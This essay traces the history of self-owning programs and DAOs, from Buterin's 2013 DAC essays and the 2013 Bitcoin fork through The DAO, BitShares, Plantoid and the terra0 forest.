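Running the manager itself in this way is still very slow. According to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), multiparty computation takes about five minutes to produce one token (roughly one short word) from a small language model with 7 billion parameters. A 200-token memo to the baker would take almost 17 hours. For a model ten times larger, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) projects that the computers would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token. Sending that much data over a 100-megabit connection would take 24 to 77 minutes, however fast the processors are.

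Researchers have made progress on the growing overhead that worried Buterin. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes a way to hide several secrets in one curve, and the number of secrets can grow with the number of computers. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, this cut total communication by a factor of 1.4 to 6.8 compared with an earlier protocol. But running large language models privately still takes a thousand to a hundred thousand times the resources of ordinary computation. Trusted hardware adds less than 7 per cent overhead, so it is the obvious choice for anyone willing to trust the chip and whoever has physical access to it.

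### Prices that creep upwards

A company that can keep its key safe still has to decide when to use it. *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (Buterin, 2013) distinguished facts a company can verify by calculation from facts it cannot. For example, the company can check that a submitted number is prime and contains the digits 123456789, but it cannot calculate whether a reported temperature of 17 degrees in Berlin is correct.

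Bitcoin faces this problem with the order of payments and solves it by paying miners to agree with the majority. Buterin considered using the same method to determine the price of bitcoin, so that the software could create more coins when the price was high and fewer when it was low. Each miner would report a price, the software would take the median of the last thousand reports, and miners whose reports were too far from the median would lose their reward.

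Suppose the true price is $114, and a miner with 5 per cent of the computing power is almost certain that anything from $113 to $115 will be acceptable. Miners receive the new coins and gain from a higher reported price, so this miner reports $115. When others do the same, honest miners have to raise their reports to stay within the margin. Soon $116 is acceptable, then $117 and $118, until the currency collapses in hyperinflation.

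Buterin wrote that the miner's report might raise the median to $114.05, but that is the average of 95 reports of $114 and five of $115. The median of those reports is still $114. If the honest reports were spread evenly between $113.50 and $114.50, the median would rise by less than 3 cents, so one miner has less influence than Buterin suggested. But his argument doesn't depend on a single miner. All miners gain from a higher price and each has reason to expect the others to exaggerate, and a median gives no protection when most reporters want to move it in the same direction.

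Giving the vote to coin holders would reverse the problem, since they don't want new coins and would report prices that were too low. Buterin's better suggestion was to use prices from trades on a decentralized exchange, where a cheat would have to spend money to move the market. He compared the rigging of prices to the LIBOR scandal, in which bankers manipulated an important interest rate, and conceded that even human institutions had failed to prevent such conspiracies. About six weeks later, Daniel Larimer claimed that BitShares could discover honest prices in a way that "cannot be manipulated". His claim was too strong, since a trader with enough money can distort a small market for as long as the software takes to read the price.

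Buterin was more optimistic about getting honest reports of the weather, since nobody has much to gain by lying about the temperature in Berlin unless the company sells crop insurance. In that case, farmers would want to report droughts and insurers would want to deny them. He expected their votes to partly cancel out, which requires that neither side have many more votes than the other.

### Passwords, repairs and takeovers

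The company would deal with the outside world mostly through APIs, which let one program give instructions to another. Many services identify a customer by a secret API key, which works like a password. The company can split the key among a thousand computers, but one of them must eventually send the whole key to the service. If the storage company rents servers this way, whoever runs the computer that sends the order can keep the key and use it to rent other servers at the company's expense.

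Signed orders would solve this. The computers could jointly sign a message to rent one server for a month, and the computer that delivered it could not alter the order or write another. But the service would have to accept signatures instead of passwords, and Buterin thought the industry was far from adopting this as a standard.

He had no technical answer for when a service changes its API or shuts down, or when the company needs new code. He thought the company would have to rely on people, as Bitcoin had in March 2013 when its blockchain split and the community intervened. In IOG's account, Hoskinson recalls that this need for updates drew him and his colleagues to DACs. A central body that approved the changes would defeat the purpose. Stan Larimer's anonymous programmers would not solve this either, because somebody has to decide which of their changes to accept.

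In a hostile takeover, somebody gains enough votes to empty the company's wallet. An attacker could do this with a Sybil attack from a botnet, a network of infected computers. Buterin suggested preventing this by requiring each computer to prove that it controls 100 bitcoins. If a thousand honest computers had done so, an attacker would need more than 100,000 bitcoins (about $11.4 million at $114 each) to outnumber them. He also proposed placing these coins in an address partly under the network's control, as a bond that cheats would forfeit.

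The bond works well against one dishonest computer but less well against a successful takeover, because an attacker who controls the network also controls its part of the bond and can release his own coins. He pays only for the use of the money. Borrowing $11.4 million for a month at 10 per cent a year would cost about $95,000, so the attack could be worthwhile even if the wallet contained far less than $11.4 million. The main obstacle would be finding a lender, or buying so many coins without driving up the price.

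Buterin also suggested having shareholders with special voting rights and a share of the profits, who would want to protect their investment. Encouraging them to work together would help them repair the company but also make it easier for them to conspire against it.

### Identity Corp

Buterin applied the idea to a particular business in *Bootstrapping a Decentralized Autonomous Corporation, Part 3* (Buterin, 2013). He thought DACs might suit services that break the law, networks that are more efficient without a centre, and natural monopolies, where having many competing providers makes little sense. His example, Identity Corp, was a natural monopoly. It would give each person one digital identity that they could use to sign messages.

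An ordinary key can prove that the same person wrote two messages, but not that two different people did, because anyone can create a second key. Identity Corp would allow each person only one identity, so two identities would mean two people. This would be useful for giving one thing to each person, such as a free sample, a vote or a welfare payment. Buterin did not want a company or government to run the system, because a company could charge monopoly prices once everyone depended on it and a government could revoke a dissident's identity as punishment.

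The company would have to tell people apart by their faces, fingerprints, irises or DNA. Buterin proposed that human agents scan applicants and send the results to the network. Because the network would receive only data, a dishonest agent could make up a fingerprint, so he wanted each applicant to visit several agents, preferably ones the system picked at random. The network would reject anyone whose measurements matched an existing identity, and a decentralized "court" would deal with fraud discovered later.

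If a fraction $q$ of the agents are corrupt and an applicant must visit $k$ of them, the chance that all of them are corrupt is about $q^k$. With 10 per cent corrupt and three visits, the chance is one in a thousand. A fraudster who easily submits a million imaginary people would therefore succeed with about a thousand of them, while the other applications would fail because nobody turns up at an honest agent's office. Requiring six visits would reduce this to about one success, but honest applicants would also have to travel to six offices. A fee for each application would also discourage fraud, though it would exclude some poor people.

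Fraudsters with false identities had the most to gain from SocialCoin, one of Buterin's proposed uses for the system. This currency would pay everyone in the world the same income. Buterin estimated that it could safely create new coins worth 2 per cent of the money supply each year, partly to replace coins whose owners had died without passing on their passwords. If SocialCoin replaced all the world's money, about $40 trillion, it could pay each person $114 a year. A fraudster with a thousand false identities would then collect $114,000 a year.

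Buterin could not find a safe way to choose the agents. Requiring them to deposit money would not be enough, because in practice just 5 or 10 per cent of them might be able to commit fraud on a large scale. Giving each person one vote on the choice would require the identities that the system was supposed to create. He concluded that a purely decentralized version was probably impossible. The best he could hope for was a hybrid, somewhere between a legal constitution and a true decentralized network, in which people did much of the work of maintaining the network's integrity while its cryptography kept them to the original mission.

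### Software directing people

Other writers were more confident that software could replace managers. Duivestein and Savalle (2014) wrote in *Bitcoin: It's the platform, not the currency, stupid!* that automation "can start top down" and make white-collar employees obsolete. Department of Justice Canada's *More than Money* suggested that automation could eventually make even chief executives redundant. One admirer on Hacker News imagined an economy of ownerless firms that would put every profit-seeking competitor out of business.

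Buterin observed that people had so far studied artificial intelligence, which works by itself, and software tools, which work under human direction. In a decentralized autonomous corporation (DAC), software would instead direct humans. He did not expect it to control them tightly, because it would hire them for the tasks that need the most freedom and creativity.

But the results of those tasks are also the hardest for a program to judge. If the bakery's program pays by the loaf, the baker can save effort by baking bad ones. If it pays her a share of the sales, her income falls when roadworks keep customers away. A human manager can taste the bread and see the roadworks. Buterin gave the example of somebody who discovers a useful new API, and asked how the company would know what to pay them. Bitcoin doesn't have this problem because its shareholders work on it in the hope of a higher price.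 He described their enthusiasm as a "quasi-religion" and doubted that many companies would inspire one. For other companies, he suggested coarse financial incentives and a community that would settle the details. Shareholders and contractors would then make the judgements that managers had made, and the program would only run the payroll.

Garrod (2016), in *The Real World of the Decentralized Autonomous Society*, argued that the idea's supporters take freedom to mean freedom from the state and neglect capital's power over people's lives. The bakery's program would give the baker no vote, and it would still collect profits for the shareholders. If she fell ill and needed a week's wages in advance, she would have no manager to persuade, and the program could pay her only if somebody had already written a rule allowing it.

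## Sorting organizations from agents, 2014 to 2016

By the spring of 2014, the people designing companies without managers no longer agreed on what to call them. The term DAC now competed with Johnston's "decentralized applications" and Buterin's "decentralized autonomous organizations", and Daniel Larimer complained that people mistook a DAC for an ordinary company selling its shares to the public. In April, lecture slides by the legal scholar De Filippi (2014), titled *Ethereum*, put decentralized autonomous organizations and autonomous agents under separate headings and labelled only the agents self-sufficient. On 6 May, Buterin published a terminology guide in which he tried to define all of these terms. Some of the things they describe have owners by definition, while others might have none.

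### Six kinds of system

Buterin defined a smart contract more narrowly than Szabo had. Two or more parties put digital assets into it, and software later divides the assets using a formula that depends on information unknown at the start. Suppose Ruth hires a designer to build her a website for $500. She locks the money in the contract, and the designer sends the contract a message when the site is ready. If Ruth agrees that it is, the contract pays him. If he gives up, it returns her money. If they disagree, a judge decides after seven days.

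A smart contract in this sense has a fixed number of parties, though some may join later. For example, an offer to sell 50 units of one asset to whoever brings 10 units of another needs only one buyer. Buterin found contracts harder to classify when any number of parties could join one side. If Ruth wants protection against a fall in the value of her savings, many speculators might take the other side of the bet. He counted this as a smart contract because she is buying a service, but he would not have counted it if she were in it for profit, so identical code could fall into either class.

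A decentralized application has an unlimited number of participants on every side and need not involve money. The file-sharing network BitTorrent is Buterin's main example. BitTorrent's participants can stay anonymous because each exchange is independent of the others. Other applications, such as the storage network Maidsafe, keep track of which participants have behaved well. Participants must not be able to sell that reputation, or it becomes a kind of property.

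Property is central to the decentralized organization, or DO. Buterin described any organization as property plus rules for how people may join or leave and how they may use the property. In a chain of stores, investors join by buying shares, employees join when an investor or an authorized colleague hires them, and customers come and go freely. A DO has the same kind of rules, but they are written in code and a blockchain enforces them. Shareholders might elect directors by sending votes to a contract, and locks like those in Szabo's car could let the DO control vehicles and buildings.

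People make the decisions in a decentralized organization (DO), while in a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), software makes them and hires people for tasks it cannot do. Buterin summed this up as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". A DAO also needs internal capital, which is valuable property it can use to reward people. He would call a system without such capital a decentralized application.

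A DAC is a DAO that pays dividends. People can make money from other DAOs by taking part in them, but not by investing. Buterin admitted that this difference was murky, since anyone who holds a DAO's tokens gains if their price rises.

Finally, an autonomous agent needs no particular human. People may have built its hardware, but nobody has to know that the agent exists. Buterin ranked such agents by versatility. A simple one might rent servers from a fixed list of companies, while a better one could work out how to rent from any company, given a link to its website. A more advanced agent might rewrite its own software, and one more advanced still might enter new industries. The most versatile would be a full artificial intelligence.

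### Sorting eight cases

Most of these classes differ on four points: whether the number of parties is fixed, whether the system has internal capital, whether people or software make the decisions at the center, and whether people or machines do the work at the edges. Buterin drew the last two as a chart with four quadrants. The remaining quadrant, with humans at the center and machines at the edges, contains what he called plain old robots. In the table, "stated" marks a class that Buterin himself assigned, and "inferred" marks one that follows from his definitions.

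| Case | Fixed parties? | Internal capital? | Center | Edges | Class | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's website contract | Yes | Only the locked payment | Formula, with a judge | People | Smart contract | Stated |
| Bitcoin | No | Yes | Software | People | DAO, barely | Stated |
| BitTorrent | No | No | Software | People | Decentralized application | Stated |
| Computer virus | No | Usually none | Software | Software | Autonomous agent | Stated |
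| StorJ | No | Yes | Software | Mostly software | Autonomous agent | Inferred |
| Hearn's car | No | Yes | Software | Software and people | Between agent and DAO | Inferred |
| Shareholder company moved onto a blockchain | No | Yes | People | People | DO | Stated |
| Factory robot | Does not apply | Its owner's | People | Machine | Robot | Inferred |

Buterin gave the virus as his example of an autonomous agent that already existed, but it fits his own description badly. He also wrote that autonomous agents have internal capital, and an ordinary virus has no money or anything else to pay with and survives by taking computing time for free.

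StorJ is the easier of the two inferred agents to classify, because Buterin described a self-replicating cloud service that uses its profits to rent servers, which is essentially StorJ. That service has customers, so having human customers cannot be enough to turn an agent into a DAO, but employing people might be. StorJ buys page designs and installation scripts from people, but a copy could run on one server for a long time without either. Hearn's car cannot change its own brake pads, so it needs mechanics every year. That makes it closer to a DAO, although Hearn called it an autonomous agent. If a robot garage opened nearby, the same car would become an agent without any change to its code.

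Some people thought Bitcoin was too simple to be a DAO, since it does not think and hires nobody except miners. Buterin replied that a system intelligent enough to need no people would be an AI, so a DAO had to be something less than an AI. He still had to explain how a DAO differs from a DO.

### The fork of March 2013

A large enough group of members can take control of either a DO or a DAO. Miners with most of Bitcoin's computing power can reverse payments, and the people who supply a DAC with data can agree to submit false data so that it sends them its money. Buterin proposed that such collusion is a bug in a DAO and a feature in a DO. Shareholders who band together to replace a board are using their votes as intended, while miners who band together to reverse a payment are attacking the system. He then tested this distinction on a difficult case, in which miners banded together to reverse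 payments and almost everyone was grateful.

On the evening of 11 March 2013, a miner produced a block that changed the status of more than 5,000 transactions. The latest version of Bitcoin's software, 0.8, used a new database and accepted the block. Many computers running older versions rejected it because their database had to lock each record before changing it and could not hold more than 10,000 locks at once. In *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem*, Andresen (2013) explained that this limit had unintentionally become a rule of the network. The rule was also unreliable because the number of locks varied from one computer to another.

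The network now had two blockchains, and about 60 per cent of the mining power was on the newer software, version 0.8. Gavin Andresen, the lead developer, at first wanted to side with the majority, as Bitcoin's rules do. Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, which follows the developers' chat log, shows why two of his colleagues disagreed. Computers on 0.8 could read both chains and would switch to the old one if it became longer, but many computers on the older software would never accept the new chain, however long it grew. The split would therefore end by itself if most miners went back to 0.7.

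The operator of BTC Guild, a group of miners who shared their earnings, then wrote that he could "single handedly" restore the old chain's majority. According to Princeton CITP, the new chain then had roughly two thirds of all mining power and the old chain one third, and his pool had between 20 and 30 per cent. If it had 25 per cent, moving it would have raised the old chain's share from 33 to 58 per cent. He asked the developers to confirm that they wanted this, and they did within two minutes. A second pool, Slush, also downgraded. A few developers held a cryptographic key for sending warnings to every copy of the software, and used it to tell people to stop mining on 0.8.

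The block numbers in Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013) show how completely the miners switched to the old chain. At one point the new chain was 13 blocks ahead. The old chain then grew by 16 blocks while the new one grew by three, and the two were level at 06:19. The network abandoned 24 blocks, whose miners lost about $26,000 in new coins. One user reversed a $10,000 payment to the company OKPay to see whether it was possible.

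Buterin considered this a deliberate 51% attack that the community regarded as legitimate, and he thought it made Bitcoin a DO on that occasion. He concluded that it was still best to call Bitcoin a DAO, "with an imperfection in its implementation of autonomy".

The size of the imperfection depends on what would have happened if nobody had conferred. Bitcoin Magazine held that Bitcoin would have carried on and that people with old software would only have had to upgrade. Princeton CITP, which attributes that opinion to Buterin, replied that the split would have lasted for days, because many miners left their machines unattended, and that thieves would have had time to spend the same coins on both chains. It also suggested that some miners might stay on the old chain permanently, because a miner with a tenth of the competition earns ten times as many coins. That last argument is weaker than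 it looks, because the software adjusts the difficulty of mining only every 2,016 blocks, and until then a miner finds blocks no faster on the smaller chain. At a tenth of the normal speed, 2,016 blocks take 20 weeks. But the OKPay payment shows that even a few days of confusion carried a real danger of theft.

### Legitimate collusion

Bitcoin's software would handle a robbery the same way it handled the rescue of March 2013. In both cases, a majority of the mining power builds a longer chain, and every node switches to it. Buterin compared the difference to that between a gang and a government, which may both collect money from the same shopkeepers, though people accept only the government's right to do so. If Bitcoin's users came to see such interventions as the pools' normal job, Bitcoin would turn from a DAO into a DO without any change to its code. His distinction between DAOs and DOs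 therefore describes the people involved at least as much as the software.

His guide also provides the basis for a better test. He wrote that Bitcoin is meant to do whatever results when everyone follows their own interest without wanting any specific outcome. One can check this by asking what happens if the participants never confer. Bitcoin keeps adding blocks, while a company whose shareholders never vote ends up without a board. One can also check whether the code counts votes and acts on the result, as a DO's code does but Bitcoin's doesn't.

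By this test, autonomy is a matter of degree, and one can measure it by how often people have to step in. They stepped in during the 2013 fork and also in August 2010, when an arithmetic error let a transaction create 184 billion coins. Developers published new software, and a chain without those coins overtook the old one 53 blocks after the split. Two rescues in a little over four years is a good record for a machine, but people who can step in to repair a system can also step in for other reasons. Bitcoin Magazine asked whether the same few pools might reverse a million-dollar theft or block payments from an illegal market. It answered that individual miners would leave any pool that abused its power, as many had left the pool Deepbit in 2011 when it passed half of the network's mining power. That protects Bitcoin's rules only as long as miners want to keep them.

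### An account without a key

In 2013 Buterin wanted a thousand computers to share a private key, so that no single host could take a company's money. His *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014) describes contract accounts, which have no private key. People control Ethereum's other kind of account with private keys, as in Bitcoin. A contract account consists of a balance, a program and some storage. When a message arrives, the program runs and can update the storage, pay money out or send messages to other contracts. Only the program can spend the balance, and there is no private key that a host could copy to take the money.

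Each node runs the program itself when it checks a new block. Suppose a storage contract holds 10 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the owner of one node edits his copy of the program so that it pays everything to him. Every other node still calculates that the contract has 10 ether, so they reject his block. If he switches his computer off, the contract keeps running on the other nodes.

The *Ethereum Whitepaper* describes a file-storage service built this way. Ruth encrypts her file and cuts it into pieces, as in the Storj network, but a contract holds her money. At regular intervals, the contract selects a piece at random and pays the first person who proves they have it. The service resembles StorJ, except that its wallet is not on a rented server.

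The sender of a message pays for the computing it causes, which is measured in units called gas. A program halts when its gas runs out, so nobody can jam the network with a program that never ends. In the white paper's example, the sender offers to pay for up to 2,000 units at 0.001 ether each, so the network sets aside 2 ether. The message uses 850 units and the program 187, so the sender pays 1.037 ether and gets 0.963 back.

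A contract account has serious limits as a host for a self-owning program. It runs only when somebody "pokes" it with a message, so it cannot pay a monthly bill on its own. Its author could have it reward whoever sends the message, but in the example the reward would have to exceed 1.037 ether. Anyone can read its storage, so it cannot keep the password to an ordinary server account secret. It can use a price or a temperature only if someone reports it. Because every node repeats every step, it suits short calculations, and a website or a large database has to be hosted elsewhere. The contract account solves the host problem for StorJ's money and the rules for spending it, but the rest of StorJ would still need an outside host.

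A contract can pass the key test of self-ownership and still have an owner if its code sends every coin it earns to its author. A DAC with shareholders fails the profit test, however well its code protects the funds. A DO fails the key test in substance, since its members can vote to take the money out. An autonomous agent may pass both tests, but it can also fail one. For example, a virus that steals bank passwords can run without its author's help, but he still benefits from it.

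### Other ways of drawing the lines

The *Ethereum Whitepaper* also defines a DAO, but differently, as an entity whose members or shareholders, "perhaps with a 67% majority", may spend its funds and change its code. Since nobody can edit a contract once it is on the blockchain, the main contract stores the addresses of other contracts that do the work. Any member can propose replacing one of these addresses, the others vote, and when two thirds agree, a final message makes the change. In a group of nine, six members could replace the contract that pays suppliers with one that pays themselves. The code is designed to let a majority make such changes, so under the May 2014 guide the entity is a DO. Buterin had therefore published both senses of "DAO" before anyone had built a well-known one.

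David Johnston and his co-authors used a much wider category, the decentralized application, or dapp. According to Finyear's *The emergence of Dapps*, a reprint of their paper, a dapp must be completely open source, operate autonomously and have no entity that controls most of its tokens. Packt's *Decentralized applications*, a textbook chapter, describes Johnston's three types of dapp, based on whether a dapp has its own blockchain, uses another's or relies only on the protocols of an existing system. The chapter treats DAOs, DACs and DOs as dapps.

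Johnston's test is about how widely people share control, whereas Buterin asked whether people or software exercise it. A company on a blockchain would meet Johnston's condition on tokens if its founder held 49 per cent of them but fail it at 51 per cent, even if its code were the same. Johnston classed Bitcoin as a dapp, while Buterin thought its coins put it just beyond that class. BitTorrent is one of Buterin's clearest examples of a decentralized application, but it had no tokens in 2014, so Johnston's condition could not be applied to it.

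Melanie Swan's book *Blockchain: Blueprint for a New Economy* (2015) ranks the terms by increasing complexity and autonomy. It starts with smart contracts, then moves to dapps, DAOs and DACs, and finally decentralized autonomous societies, in which many such programs would operate together. The ranking is easier to remember than Buterin's charts, but it depends on complexity and autonomy rising together, although a virus, for example, is far simpler than a company and needs far less help.

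By 2021, scholars had settled on people as the essential part of a DAO. In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, Samer Hassan and Primavera De Filippi define a DAO as a blockchain-based system "that enables people to coordinate and govern themselves" through self-executing rules, free of central control. They add that the term now refers to organizations that run as smart contracts on an existing blockchain, which excludes Bitcoin. They leave open what "autonomous" means. It could mean that the software runs without any human intervention, or only that no small group can control the organization, which could also be true of organizations that don't use software.

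### BitShares

Daniel Larimer tried to build the DAC as he had described it. In a debate in Miami in early 2014, which Early Days of Ethereum's *cointalk 015* transcribes, he said that a blockchain should be run like a business, with transaction fees as its revenue and mining as its largest expense. BitShares would therefore do without mining and pay the savings to shareholders as dividends. Its first product would be a bank like the one he had described in 2013, lending digital dollars against its own shares. The software would sell a borrower's shares if their price fell too far.

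Larimer's BitShares went live in July 2014. Shareholders elected 101 delegates, who took turns adding blocks instead of racing to solve puzzles. The lending worked much as planned, with software holding the collateral and no loan officers. But the software needed the dollar price of BitShares shares, and it came to rely on the median of prices published by the delegates. Buterin had worried about the same arrangement with miners reporting the prices. Later that year BitShares also began to issue new shares to pay delegates, many of whom were its developers. This diluted its shareholders, although Larimer had criticised Bitcoin for diluting its holders to pay miners.

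BitShares kept the shares, the automatic bank and the lack of a head office, but dropped the idea that software would manage the company. Shareholders elected the people who ran it, and candidates campaigned for their votes. In Buterin's terms, its lending therefore worked like a DAC, but it was governed as a DO.

### The DAO of 2016

The DAO, a venture fund that opened on Ethereum on 30 April 2016, had even less automation at its center. Its creators at the German start-up Slock.it wanted a large pool of capital with no manager. Investors sent ether to a contract account and received tokens, and the fund soon had about $150 million from some 11,000 people, according to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*. Anyone could ask the fund for money, and token holders voted on each request, with one vote per token. A vote counted only if holders of at least a fifth of the tokens took part, or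 more for large requests. Volunteers called curators checked who was behind an address before the contract could pay it.

The DAO took the keyless treasury, the absence of directors and the hiring of outside contractors from the proposals of 2013. But it had no business rules beyond counting votes, so it could not evaluate a project or detect poor work by a contractor. Because its investors made every decision, The DAO was a DO rather than a DAO under the definitions in the May 2014 guide.

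The theft of June 2016, in which an attacker exploited a flaw in the rules for leaving the fund, was a second test of Buterin's distinction between bugs and features. The same rules held the stolen ether in a separate contract for about four weeks before anyone could spend it. Buterin and others proposed using this time to change Ethereum itself. Charles Hoskinson, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected on his blog on 20 June that "you don't change the lab when someone performs a poorly formed experiment". He pointed out that victims of earlier thefts and faulty contracts had received no such help, and suspected that people close to the Ethereum Foundation wanted to protect themselves.

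The change went ahead on 20 July. Most miners and users installed software that moved the ether to a new contract, from which investors could withdraw it. Nobody signed this transfer with a key, and The DAO's code did not allow it. A minority refused the new software and continued the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

In March 2013, nearly everybody had considered the collusion legitimate. This time opinion was divided, and the blockchain split in two. Judged by what its users accept, the same software, with the same history up to that day, was a DO on one chain and a DAO on the other. The rescue also showed a limit of the contract account, which protects a program's money from each of its hosts but not from most of them acting together with the users' approval. A self-owning program that became unpopular enough could lose its money in the same way,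 though its opponents would have to persuade thousands of people to change their software.

### Votes by the token

After The DAO, the word "DAO" came to mean an organization like that fund. New groups such as MolochDAO copied its model of a shared treasury with voting members, and companies such as Aragon offered ready-made contracts. The model probably spread because counting votes takes only a few dozen lines of code, while nobody in 2016 could write software fit to manage a business. Voting tokens were also easy to sell. DL News' *Vitalik Buterin* describes a present-day DAO as a collective in which token owners propose and vote on changes to a protocol's code and on how to use its resources. People make the decisions at the center, and much of the automation has moved to the edges, where contracts carry out those decisions.

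In The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026), Buterin recalls that DAOs inspired Ethereum, but he now calls the usual design, a treasury controlled by token-holder votes, inefficient and easy to capture. He says people who have to vote every week take part eagerly for a month and then lose interest. He also argues that a system in which tokens decide disputed facts is never safe when it controls more money than the tokens are worth. If all the tokens cost $10 million and their holders can decide who receives $50 million, someone can profit by buying a majority. He would like AI to ease the burden on voters without replacing them, and he still wants DAOs to look after projects whose founders have left, which Maxwell had hoped StorJ could manage alone.

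Low turnout is already a practical problem. DL News reports that inactivity has left many DAOs open to hostile takeovers, and that critics of Aave and Uniswap, two of the best known, think voters there have little control over major decisions. In October 2026, holders of the SPELL token voted to close Abracadabra, a lending project that once held more than $6 billion. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that this was the second attempt, and that it passed after the minimum turnout fell from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. At the price that day, 300 million tokens cost about $26,000.

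## Artworks and a forest meant to pay for themselves, 2009 to 2018

In 2009, seven years before The DAO opened, the artist Caleb Larsen built *A Tool to Deceive and Slaughter*, a black acrylic cube that repeatedly listed itself for auction on eBay. Larsen and a few other artists built and exhibited self-owning machines, while programmers mostly wrote about them.

### A box that is always for sale

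Larsen's idea began as a joke with a friend who sold moped parts online. They wished for a product that would list itself on eBay. In WNYC's *Forever for Sale*, Larsen recalls that a few months later Damien Hirst sold more than $200 million of his art at Sotheby's, on the same weekend as Wall Street's first big fall. Larsen was finishing graduate school with a lot of debt and wanted to find ways to make money as an artist.

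The cube is eight inches wide and contains a small computer with a network cable. According to Robot Monkeys' *A Tool to Deceive and Slaughter*, it contacts a server every ten minutes, and the server checks whether the cube is being auctioned on eBay and starts an auction if it isn't. The contract reprinted by Top Art News (2010) sets a seven-day cycle. Rhizome's *A Tool to Deceive and Slaughter (2009)* explains that when somebody buys the cube, the current owner has to send it to the buyer, who has to plug it in again.

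The first buyer, Terence Spies, paid $6,500. Larsen was to receive 15 per cent of any increase in price at later sales. Robot Monkeys recorded a price of $7,500. At that price, Spies would have gained $1,000 and owed Larsen $150.

Nothing in the box stops an owner from unplugging it. Szabo's car lock would have physically prevented such a breach of the contract, but Larsen relied on the owner's wish to protect an investment. The contract defines the work as the cube together with its perpetual auction, so an unplugged cube is no longer a Larsen and is worth only as much as its parts. If the parts would fetch $100, Spies would lose $6,400 by unplugging it. That would deter an investor, but not somebody who only wants a black cube on a shelf. WNYC's interviewer suggested that a collector might declare the unplugged box a more interesting work. Larsen replied that it would then be the collector's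 artwork, as Robert Rauschenberg had made a new work by erasing a de Kooning drawing.

The box did go on sale, and Larsen had automated the seller's work, but it fails all three tests of self-ownership. It has no money of its own, the seller keeps the sale price minus Larsen's share, and the buyer holds title, though perhaps only for a week. It also doesn't cover its running costs, since its owner supplies the electricity and somebody has to run the server.

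### A steel flower that commissions its successor

Plantoid, first shown at the Ars Electronica festival in 2015, is a steel flower with lights and motors that was meant to have its own money. An Ethereum contract contains its rules. STWST's *plantoid* credits the work to the legal scholar Primavera De Filippi with David Bovill, Vincent Roundaut and Sara Renaud, though early reviews name the artist as Okhaos.

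In her chapter of the 2017 collection that opens with Catlow's *Artists Re:Thinking the Blockchain Introduction*, De Filippi explains how the flower reproduces. Suppose Ruth sees it in a gallery and sends $20 to its bitcoin wallet. The flower lights up, plays music and moves. Once the wallet reaches a set sum, the contract issues a call for artists, welders and programmers to propose a successor. Myers (2015), in *Plantoid*, quotes an example of $1,000 from the project's website. Proposals must follow the parent flower's rules, which may specify size or materials. Donors vote by sending tiny bitcoin payments to the address of the proposal they prefer. Votes are weighted by the size of each donor's gift, so if the set sum is $1,000, Ruth has 2 per cent of the total. The winner receives the money, builds the new flower and writes its rules.

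In this design, the donors choose the artist. The choice was narrower in 2015. CoinDesk's *This Robot Plant Needs You and Bitcoin to Reproduce* quoted the project's website that year as saying the contract would commission "a team of humans Okhaos has found".

The artist is also due a royalty on whatever the new flower and its descendants collect. De Filippi suggests 1 per cent. She calls this a "legitimate pyramid scheme" that encourages artists to make attractive flowers and let others copy them. But a flower that reaches its $1,000 target would earn the artist only $10 in royalties, so it would take a hundred such flowers to equal the original fee. The fee, which is paid before the artist starts work, is therefore a much larger incentive.

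A dishonest artist could exploit this. If other people have given $490 and a welder adds $510, the wallet reaches $1,000 and she holds 51 per cent of the vote, so she can choose her own proposal and collect nearly the whole sum. The contract cannot check whether she then builds anything. Maxwell had required a bond from anyone who sold StorJ an installation script, but De Filippi's design requires no deposit from artists.

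Art was easier to experiment with than storage or transport because the stakes were small. Few people would ruin their reputation for $490, and if Plantoid hires a bad artist, it gets an ugly flower, whereas a bad upgrade to Hearn's car could kill somebody. Plantoid also doesn't need a competitive product. StorJ would have lost customers to any cheaper rival, but Ruth gives $20 because she likes the flower, so she has no reason to look for a cheaper one. The gallery also helps by providing the room and the visitors.

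The wallet was the weakest part of the first Plantoid's design. Myers pointed out in 2015 that Ethereum contracts could not yet manage bitcoin. A contract could count the votes, but a person or an ordinary computer had to hold the key to the bitcoin wallet, so the first Plantoid failed the key test. Myers suggested using ether instead, which a contract can hold without a key.

Whether a Plantoid passes the profit test depends on whether its rules promise dividends to its donors. Kate Vass Galerie's *Primavera De Filippi* lists Plantoid #5 as sold out, and Gazelli Art House's *Plantoid14* is a listing in the gallery's online shop. Unless the buyers received something less than ownership, De Filippi's claim that Plantoids "cannot be purchased or owned by anyone" is untrue of those two.

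The Plantoids are numbered up to at least 16. Gazelli Art House's *Primavera De Filippi* shows Plantoid16, from 2023, which produces animated poetry when somebody sends it cryptocurrency. A mother and daughter flower also appeared together in London in 2017. The numbers don't show how many flowers were paid for with donations to an earlier one, so they are weak evidence that the reproductive cycle works without De Filippi.

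*Arborithms* (De Filippi, 2024) describes her later project, which replaces commissioned sculptures with digital trees that exist entirely on the blockchain. Each tree is a token whose number encodes its appearance, and people can breed any two trees to create a third that inherits from both. Without commissions, there is no risk of paying an artist who builds nothing, but the trees do not own themselves because people own the tokens.

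### A forest in debt to its founders

Plantoid lived on gifts, but a group in Berlin wanted to support a forest by selling wood. Paul Seidler and Paul Kolling developed the idea as students at the Berlin University of the Arts, and Max Hampshire soon joined them. Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire (2016), in *terra0*, cited Larsen's box, julz's forum thread, StorJ, Hearn's car and Buterin's articles. The simplest version of their design has six steps:

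1. The founders sell terra0 tokens to raise money, buy a piece of forest and sign it over to a smart contract. The tokens are debts that the contract has to repay.
2. Every six months, a program on an ordinary server fetches a satellite image and estimates the number, age and condition of the trees.
3. An oracle, a service that copies outside data onto a blockchain, passes these estimates to the contract. A separate timer service activates the contract.
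4. The contract calculates how much wood it can sell without shrinking the tree population, and offers that amount as "Woodtokens".
5. Buyers pay in ether, then fell the trees and take them away themselves.
6. The contract uses the income to buy back the terra0 tokens. After it has bought the last one, nobody has a financial claim on the forest, and the contract can save up for more land.

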